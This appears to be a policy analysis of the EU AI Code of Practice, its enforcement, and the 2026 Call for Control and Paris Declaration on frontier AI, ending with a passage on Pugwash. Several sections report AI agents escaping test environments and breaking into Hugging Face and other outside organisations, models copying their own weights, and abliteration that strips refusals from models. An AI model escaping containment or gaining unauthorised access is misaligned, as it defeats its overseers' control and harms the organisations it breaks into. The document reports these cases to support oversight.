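The first draft named six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four remained compulsory. The chairs had merged automated AI research into loss of control and moved discrimination to a list of further risks that companies might consider. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected that the Code was narrowing it. The final version partly addresses this objection by keeping the same four compulsory risks but also requiring signatories to look for systemic risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

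Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They list possible sources, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The list closely resembles the statement scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024.

Lawmakers put loss of control into European rules before the researchers did. A recital of the Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, mentions problems of control connected with "alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves, but recitals impose no duties of their own. The drafters' contribution was smaller than introducing the idea, but probably more useful. They turned a passing mention into a subject that every signatory must assess for every model covered, and defined it in enough detail to test against.

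### External evaluation

The third draft separately committed companies to obtaining independent external assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model, before release. In the final chapter, the requirement is in an appendix and covers only the tests. This is a real loss because evaluators who only test the model report what it can do and leave the company to decide whether a risk is acceptable, a conclusion that an outside assessor of the whole risk analysis could dispute.

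The Code still requires a signatory to have qualified outsiders test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the company began looking early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model.

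The drafters' influence is easiest to see here. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not require outsiders to do it, and the accompanying recital allows "internal or independent external testing". Other drafters could have let companies test their own models while staying within the Act. The exception for companies that find no evaluator could become an excuse, but it should apply less often as more organisations learn to evaluate models.

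### Serious incidents

The drafters replaced the Act's requirement to report incidents "without undue delay" with a timetable that starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model's copying them out itself | 5 days |
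| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The second row lists a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model copies its own weights to another computer, as an ordinary category on a reporting form. No consensus statement has put the idea to such practical use.

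Nearly every category in the table requires serious harm to have happened, so an agent that escapes from a test environment and does no damage may fall outside all of them, although safety researchers would want to know about it. Singapore and the UN panel both cite aviation as a model, and investigators there learn much from reports of near misses. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

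### What a signatory has to do

The final chapter contains ten commitments. For a company developing a new frontier model, they amount to this sequence:

1. It writes a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess and manage risks, and gives the AI Office a copy.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. The four compulsory types are always on the list.
3. It analyses each risk with tests of the model, scenarios and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities. Lighter tests begin during development.
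4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined beforehand, leaving a margin for error.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and tests again. Until the risk is acceptable, it does not release the model, or it restricts or withdraws one that is already available.
6. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model that justifies the decision to go ahead.
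7. It monitors the model in use, updates the report and reports serious incidents. It also gives named people responsibility for the risks and does not punish employees who alert the AI Office.

Steps 4 and 5 closely follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at Seoul in 2024, and the company still chooses its own tiers. Nobody had the authority to reject the frameworks promised at Seoul, but in step 6 of the Code a company sends its reasoning to the EU AI Office, which can ask for more evidence, test the model itself and begin proceedings that can end in a fine. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

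### Who signed and who refused

Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The European Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Many are small firms whose models fall well below the threshold for systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters mainly for half a dozen or so frontier developers.

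xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. "xAI supports AI safety", the company wrote in a statement that appears in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, and must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. The chapter that the safety researchers wrote was therefore the only one that Elon Musk's company would accept.

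Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the original list of signatories, and no large Chinese developer has since appeared on the Commission's list.

Meta and Z.ai had both accepted the Seoul commitments, and Z.ai also signed the call for red lines, but neither has signed the Code. Their refusals suggest that the Code has some force, since a company can accept a general promise with few consequences but considers a text more carefully when a regulator will use it. The refusals also leave a practical problem for the AI Office, which must assess Meta's methods without a template that Meta has accepted.

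### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. Rules that took effect eight days later set out how it obtains access to a model, appoints independent experts to test it and conducts proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model or have the company withdraw it.

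The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the AI Office now expected companies to have prepared. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that they came only weeks after a series of incidents at leading laboratories.

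OpenAI soon came under closer scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic over a model that had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. ‘AI must remain under human direction’ (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

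By late November the Commission had asked for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, according to Uuk's (2026) summary of the reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, which wants strict enforcement.

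As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open one that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

An investigation would face the difficult question of whether the Act applies, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. If the exclusion applies, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model without breaking Article 55, which is why lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.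 In support, the Commission can cite Article 55's explicit coverage of risks from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

The Code cannot settle the matter, because it only helps a company show compliance with the Act. Where the Act does not apply, breaking the Code carries no fine. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, under which assessment begins during development, so it would be awkward for them to argue that their internal testing concerns no one else.

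The AI Office's capacity is another limit. It has 40 staff working on AI safety, and the companies they oversee have far larger budgets, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The EU nevertheless insists that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans, as AFP reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

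### Signs of changed conduct

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. Before the Act, no European authority would have had a right to that information. The notification is the clearest sign that companies have changed their behavior.

OpenAI formally reported only one of two incidents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on the second, known as RubyGems after the software library service involved. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may have acted lawfully. The drafters' timetable could not help with the second incident if OpenAI judged that it fell below the threshold.

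The Commission says it is assessing recent safety improvements by AI laboratories, which suggests that the companies have changed something. It is harder to show that the Code caused those changes. A developer whose agents have just attacked an outside company has strong commercial and legal reasons to improve its test environments, even without the Code. California has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Good evidence of the Code's influence would be a safeguard or test that a company introduced in Europe first, before the incidents, and that its own documents attribute to a particular commitment in the Code. The companies' replies to the AI Office might contain such evidence, but they are confidential.

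There is evidence that formal powers changed what the companies handed over, or at least what they had to hand over. The AI Office found the voluntary documents inadequate and could then compel answers.

### Charges of capture

Critics have accused both the industry and the safety researchers of capturing the Code, and each charge has some evidence behind it.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that separate workshops for developers gave them privileged access. The Commission's own publicity reinforced that impression. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," Virkkunen said in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code's provisions on external assessment narrowed between March and July, which is the sort of change developers wanted.

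The arguments in defence of the unequal access are reasonable, but they do not justify it. Drafters need to ask developers which tests are feasible, since the developers will run them and know things about their models that outsiders don't. The outcome also suggests that the industry did not write the text for itself, since companies failed to remove external testing and Meta refused the text. But the chairs could have published the workshop minutes, which would have let a rights group answer the developers' arguments and let an investigator trace each weakened clause to whoever had asked for it.

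The opposite charge is that the Code reflects its drafters' own fears. Most of the people who wrote the safety chapter already studied severe risks from advanced models. Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list of risks but discrimination was removed, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Advocates have since gained a role close to enforcement too. The AI Act has its own scientific panel, separate from the UN's, whose members can formally alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, as chair and Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, as vice-chair, according to the European Commission. In November, The Future Society joined CeSIA, Russell and others in an open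 letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Code fully.

The drafters can reply that elected lawmakers had approved the recital on control, and that the chairs could not put the Code into effect themselves. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to confirm that it was adequate. The break-ins of 2026 also made loss of control look much less like a concern of only one school of thought. But they came a year after the drafting ended, so they support the drafters' judgement more than the way the Commission chose the drafters. A panel with more experts on discrimination would probably have written a different list, which would have been just as lawful.

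The workshops are the more serious of the two problems because the companies' private requests are still unknown. The chairs' names and views were public from the start, so anyone could discount their text accordingly.

### What the law added

The Act required the AI Office to arrange for a code, so there would have been one without Bengio, Samwald or Schaake. Their influence therefore lies in how this code differs from the one other drafters would have written. Much of the safety chapter would probably have been similar, because the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks already contained thresholds and safeguards. The compulsory external tests and the detailed treatment of loss of control are more likely to reflect the researchers' influence, although proving it would require the drafters' internal exchanges.

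Researchers who write a public statement depend on officials to take it up. Von der Leyen, for example, quoted the extinction statement but had no obligation to do more. The researchers who drafted the Code had more direct influence, because a company that disliked their method had to propose another and defend it. Fifteen months after the Code came out, von der Leyen's Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for evidence on subjects that the researchers had written into it, and the companies had to answer.

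Drafting also forced the researchers to be specific. Unlike the organisers of the superintelligence petition, the chairs of the Code had to decide who tests a model, how long a company has to report a breach and what happens if no evaluator is available. Opponents could then attack each provision separately, and they had some removed.

In return the researchers gave up their larger demands. A code under Article 55 can cover how a company manages the risks of a powerful model, but it cannot forbid the company to build one. The drafters also rely on officials to use what they wrote. The open letter points out that the most demanding obligations still depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to develop the means to check claims about computing power and test results. If the Commission or the courts decide that internal testing falls outside the Act, the drafters could not close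 that gap by revising the Code, and only the EU's lawmakers could.

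## Governments' declarations in autumn 2026

The EU's rules cover only companies that sell models in Europe, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply to internal testing. In autumn 2026, a wider group of governments issued legally non-binding declarations instead. On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission jointly called for control over frontier AI models. Seven weeks later, a smaller group of governments signed a second declaration in Paris, together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Both declarations describe dangers that the Delhi declaration had left out in February.

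### From company warnings to the Security Council

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Google also disclosed safety incidents, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). In September, Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed a petition that month to slow development.

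In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and open their laboratories fully to independent evaluators, Roytburg reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him, according to *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026), an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. President Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

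Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took the warnings more seriously. In an interview published on 16 September, he said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He was already talking to colleagues abroad about a political response. He texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026). Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Emmanuel Macron of France, whose government wanted the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

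Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, the day the UN's scientific panel released its brief on misaligned agents. Trump responded at the General Assembly the next day, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Kratsios had used almost the same words a year earlier, so the summer's incidents had not changed the American public position. Trump conceded that "we have to be careful", but likened people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change.

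On 23 September the Security Council held a session, organised by France, on the malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of it. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN panel. Altman and Amodei, who head two leading American AI companies, made their request one day after their own president had rejected international cooperation. The session gave the advocates' concerns unusual publicity, but it did not oblige any government to act.

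### Three requests in the Call for Control

The two-page Call begins with recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and adds that "leading scientists and executives" fear development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. It then makes three requests, each to a different group. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

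In the Call, the signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. "Mandatory" is an odd word in a request, because a test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it, and no signatory promises to pass a law that would allow this. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, said the leaders had urged "binding" safety measures, but that word never appears in the Call. For the eight EU members that signed, the request overlaps with the AI Act, which already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

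Testing before release would not alone have prevented the incidents that prompted the Call, because OpenAI's agents got out during a test. The text does not specify whether "safety protocols" cover the security of test environments.

The Call recommends that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories could start on all of this without the United States or China. But the Call does not define a serious incident or say who would receive the reports, and verbs such as "further develop" and "strengthen" let a government reply that it is already doing what the Call asks. The promise of access for every region probably made the text easier to sign for Kenya and South Africa, whose neighbours had put capacity first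 in Geneva.

The Call's boldest request is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Its powers would go far beyond those of the UN panel and the Global Dialogue. However, the Call does not set the thresholds or say what states should do once they have met. News reports made the proposal sound tougher than it was. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) uses a summary from the news agency NTB in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits, as a court would.

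The leaders took up what the companies had said about evaluators, but the Call doesn't ask anyone to slow down, which was Amodei's main request and would have cost the industry most. Støre did say at the launch that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people stay in control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

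Norway's public broadcaster asked the country's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what difference a call makes. He acknowledged that one could ask that, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report, but he saw little choice except to use every available diplomatic tool, because frontier AI research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries.

### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

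Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, with about 50 participants, many by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same text under two names, of which "Paris Declaration" is the less confusing.

The September Call mostly tells others what to do, while the Paris signatories make their own promises. The strength of each promise depends on its verb and qualifications.

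| Provision | Who promises | How firmly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers, developers | "committed to establishing" | No date |
| Test findings in a standard format, with a public repository | All | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Compliance with safety standards | All | "commit to ensure" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
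| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No deadline or named recipient |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Developers | commit to "support" | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only operations "within their control" |
| Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No promise to legislate |
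| Shared reports and classification of incidents | All | "recognize the value" | Signatories will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Safe channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The shutdown clause is the most useful one for anyone worried about loss of control. It covers training and internal use, where the summer's incidents happened and where the reach of EU law is disputed. An evaluator could check compliance by asking the company to stop a running system. But the words "within their control" exclude any copy that a thief, or the model itself, has moved to someone else's computer, and those copies would be the main problem in a severe loss of control.

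The clause on "strict compliance" with national standards adds something only where a national authority "recognises" a voluntary standard, which a company has now promised to follow. Companies already have to obey binding standards, and if an authority has set no standards, there is nothing to comply with.

The Paris text is weaker than the Call on outside evaluation. Leaders asked in September for mandatory tests and sufficient access, but in November developers promised to support evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could do without changing its practices.

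The clause on incidents is broader than its EU counterpart but much weaker. It mentions "AI control incidents" and "precursor signals of serious harm", so it would cover some near misses that the EU's reporting timetable leaves out.

Developers also "acknowledge" the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models, including by abliteration (altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests). In the same sentence, they defend the benefits of open-weight development. The signatories include Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, which publish or host such models.

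The Paris text omits the thresholds of intolerable risk in the companies' 2024 Seoul commitments, and the undertaking not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also notes the absence of shared risk limits. The text mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so they presumably still stand, but two and a half years after Seoul, governments had not managed to turn companies' private thresholds into common ones.

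### Signatories by date

Counts of the Call's supporters differ partly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre counts 22 countries. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country could have joined by then, or Finland could have been counted twice.

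| List | Governments | Companies and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; the European Commission | None |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia; four research and civil society groups |
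| Paris Declaration, 10 November | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same companies without Sakana AI; no groups listed |

The first Paris list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the second from the Dutch ministry, which does not explain why Sakana AI is no longer listed. The wording also differs by one word, "verification", which the Dutch and French versions include among the subjects that urgently need results and the Canadian version omits. It was probably a late addition, but it is in the preamble and creates no duty.

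The United States, China and India are on none of these lists. France, Britain and Japan did not join the Call but later signed in Paris. By 10 November, 15 of the Call's 20 countries, including Germany, Singapore and South Africa, were not on the Paris list. The European Commission, which has more power over frontier developers than any of the governments that signed, was not on it either.

Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, nor did any Chinese developer. xAI did not sign either, although Musk had supported Amodei's appeal two months earlier. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but did not sign. Macron nevertheless announced that he had obtained commitments from everyone.

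China's absence is harder to explain than America's. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as open to international oversight within the UN framework, which the Call asks UN members to explore. Chinese leaders may not have wanted to endorse a text that a mainly Western group had already written, or nobody may have asked them in time.

### Tracing the causes

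In February 2025, French President Macron hosted a summit in Paris whose final statement contained nothing specific about severe risks. He hosted another meeting there in November 2026, and its text includes "model misalignment, including loss of control". Advocates had pressed the same case throughout the 21 months between the meetings, and a new International AI Safety Report preceded each one. Because this pressure was steady, it cannot by itself explain the abrupt change.

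The best evidence of what prompted the Call comes from Støre. Five days before it appeared, when he had no published text to justify, he said it was very thought-provoking that the heads of three of America's largest AI companies were warning about their own businesses, and that he was in contact with foreign colleagues for this reason. The timing is consistent with his account, since the Call appeared nine days after Amodei's essay.

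The incidents alone explain the timing less well, because the public had known about the Hugging Face break-in since July. They probably made the executives' warnings believable, and they gave the Call its opening examples. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the prominence of AI at the General Assembly to both the incidents and the warnings. The meeting in New York also gave leaders who wanted to make a joint announcement in September an occasion to do so.

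None of this rules out the advocates' influence. The Call credits scientists before executives, and Stubb's office wrote that researchers and experts, as well as company heads, had issued warnings. It also cited Guterres, who ranks uncontrolled AI with the climate and inequality crises as a threat to humanity's existence. The advocates may also have influenced the executives. Amodei and Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and many of the researchers they employ share the advocates' fears. But researchers can come to fear their own systems without a campaign to persuade them, and only testimony from inside the companies could show whether the advocates' campaign or the researchers' own work led to those fears.

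#### Wording and advisers

The wording offers some clues about who advised Støre and Stubb. Neither text contains the phrase "red lines", even though Türk had used it in Geneva two weeks before the Call. The Call's demand that AI "remain under human direction, oversight and control" is too common to trace, since China's premier had said something similar in 2024. Mandatory evaluation and an international body both appear in the statement that scientists signed in Shanghai in 2025. The most distinctive idea is to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, and an earlier draft or memo containing it would be the best lead to the advisers.

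The Paris text singles out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which are three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. Bengio helped write the Code, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had all signed it. The overlap suggests that European rules shaped which dangers these companies and governments regarded as standard, but it is not conclusive, because companies' own safety frameworks had covered similar risks since the Seoul summit.

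The clause on sharing incidents resembles the pilot that Singapore's prime minister proposed in October, and therefore also the Singapore Consensus. But Singapore is not on the Paris list, and by November almost everyone discussing AI safety was asking for incident reporting.

The Paris text lists five forerunners: the Hiroshima process (a G7 initiative on advanced AI that began in 2023), the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI in Evian, the Security Council session, and the Call. It does not mention the red lines campaign, the Singapore Consensus or the UN panel. The first two omissions mean little, because governments prefer to credit their own meetings. The panel's omission is more surprising, since the General Assembly created it and it had just published a brief on loss of control. Its findings may still have reached the drafters through Bengio's appearance at the Security Council.

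Advocates had access in Paris. The four groups on the first list of signatories were Bengio's research organisation LawZero; SaferAI, a French non-profit; AI Safety Connect, represented by Nicolas Miailhe; and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. Miailhe also co-founded The Future Society, one of the organisers of the red lines call. Diplomats from Britain, Canada and Japan had attended the red lines campaign's workshops, and all three countries signed. These links make influence on the text plausible, but a signature is evidence only that the signatory approved the final version. No such link to the drafters of the September Call is publicly known.

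#### Lobbying and dependence

Company lobbying explains parts of the Paris text well. The signatories want a "predictable regulatory framework", the clause on damages offers companies "legal certainty", and the qualifications on outside evaluation protect existing practice. Leading companies may also welcome a coordinated slowdown that preserves their lead, just as Nvidia has a reason to oppose one because it sells chips to all of them.

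It explains the Call less well, because companies that wanted only gentle rules had no need to invite mandatory testing, and speaking out was risky for Anthropic. Trump had reminded AI companies of his "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" in a post that named Amodei. Roytburg notes that the Pentagon had previously designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had delayed one of the company's models.

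Middle powers' fear of dependence explains who signed the Call better than it explains when they signed. Most signatories govern countries without a leading frontier developer, and their citizens will be affected by decisions made in California and Beijing. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he hears the American president saying "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." But these governments were dependent long before September, and they are not trying to break away. Norway joined the American-led Pax Silica in the spring, and its government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* presents this as a gain for the country's economic security.

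On this evidence, the advocates influenced the content of the declarations more than the decision to issue them. They had spent years working out what to ask for, and independent evaluation, incident reporting and an international body were familiar proposals when heads of government suddenly wanted something to say.

### The advocates' own verdict

The Future of Life Institute found the Call inspiring and inadequate. On 24 September its president, Anthony Aguirre, set out four measures that he wanted every country to adopt and enforce immediately:

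- licences that companies must obtain both before they develop a system and before they release it, by guaranteeing that it is safe and controllable;
- liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors;
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

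The Call includes none of the four, and the Paris text includes only liability, which governments "recognize" as a need. Aguirre's demand for a licence before development is an improvement on pre-release testing because the requirement would apply before an experimental agent could escape.

His list is less convincing as an instruction to every country. Iceland cannot license a laboratory in San Francisco, and if it shut OpenAI out of its market, Icelanders would lose more than OpenAI would. Shutting a company out works for a large market or a bloc. The European Commission already has the power to do this, and the Call's other signatories could have gained some of that power by promising to act together, but they did not.

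CeSIA, the French organiser of the red lines call, said the Paris Declaration lacked means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect signed it anyway. Both responses are defensible. The declaration contains no penalty, and no signatory government has promised to create one. But the groups that signed can now remind OpenAI of its promise to be able to shut down a model during training, which the company would find harder to dismiss than a petition.

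On 1 December, *Ber amerikanske myndigheter bremse utviklingen* (Røise, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the American authorities to slow AI development before it was too late. The two companies may therefore have been willing to accept more than the Paris text required, provided that it applied to their competitors as well. Google, Meta and the US government were outside the declaration, so a promise to slow down would have bound only those who made it. Some advocates might argue that no stronger text could have won the companies' signatures, but the later request complicates that defence.

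### Follow-up and the Manchester Compact

By early December the follow-up consisted mainly of plans. Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy in October, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026), though the timing alone doesn't show that the Call prompted it. On 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI institutes on security, testing and evaluation. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) expressly creates no rights or obligations, and also covers computing infrastructure and military uses of AI. Still, exchanging testing methods is the sort of practical work that both declarations requested.

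Guterres returned to the subject in the Security Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods to verify risks, and a multilateral framework for risk management with independent oversight. He said that AI makers should be accountable in the same way as makers in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He had already asked for the baselines and methods in Geneva in July, before either declaration. His appeal also gave the UN panel and the Global Dialogue the central place that they had lacked in the Paris text.

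Britain has the most ambitious plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. After the Paris meeting, Britain repeated that it would take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November, Burnham named the project the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

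The G20 is attractive because the United States, China and India all belong to it. But it works by consensus, so any of them could insist on a text as mild as Delhi's. A compact that included the United States and China and set even a modest common rule for reporting incidents would reach more frontier developers than the Paris Declaration does. If Britain, as host, has to choose between that rule and American and Chinese signatures, earlier summits suggest it will choose the signatures.

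Waiting for the compact may also delay British law. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament would not need the agreement of other G20 members to require companies that operate in Britain to submit to independent testing.

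## Scientists against the nuclear arms race

Neither the United States nor China signed the autumn declarations. AI advocates who hope to make progress anyway often cite the scientists who campaigned against the nuclear arms race while both superpowers distrusted them. Their Pugwash conferences are the model for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The scientists sought influence by gaining private access to leaders, alarming the public, and proving that inspectors could verify a ban. Historians still disagree about how much any of these efforts achieved.

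### The manifesto and the Pugwash conferences

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat in supposedly safe waters, made the crew ill and killed one of them. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe how the accident drew the world's attention to a weapon that governments had developed in secret. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Ten of its eleven signatories won a Nobel Prize at some point. They warned that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt, and asked scientists from East and West to meet.

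The meeting took two years to arrange. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries gathered at the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. They came as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. They talked in private and then published their conclusions, and later conferences worked the same way.

Pugwash relied on its participants' private access to people in power. A participant could take an idea home to a minister, and a government could learn how the other side was thinking without opening negotiations. Many of the Soviet scientists had this access, and some of the Americans stayed in close touch with the White House.

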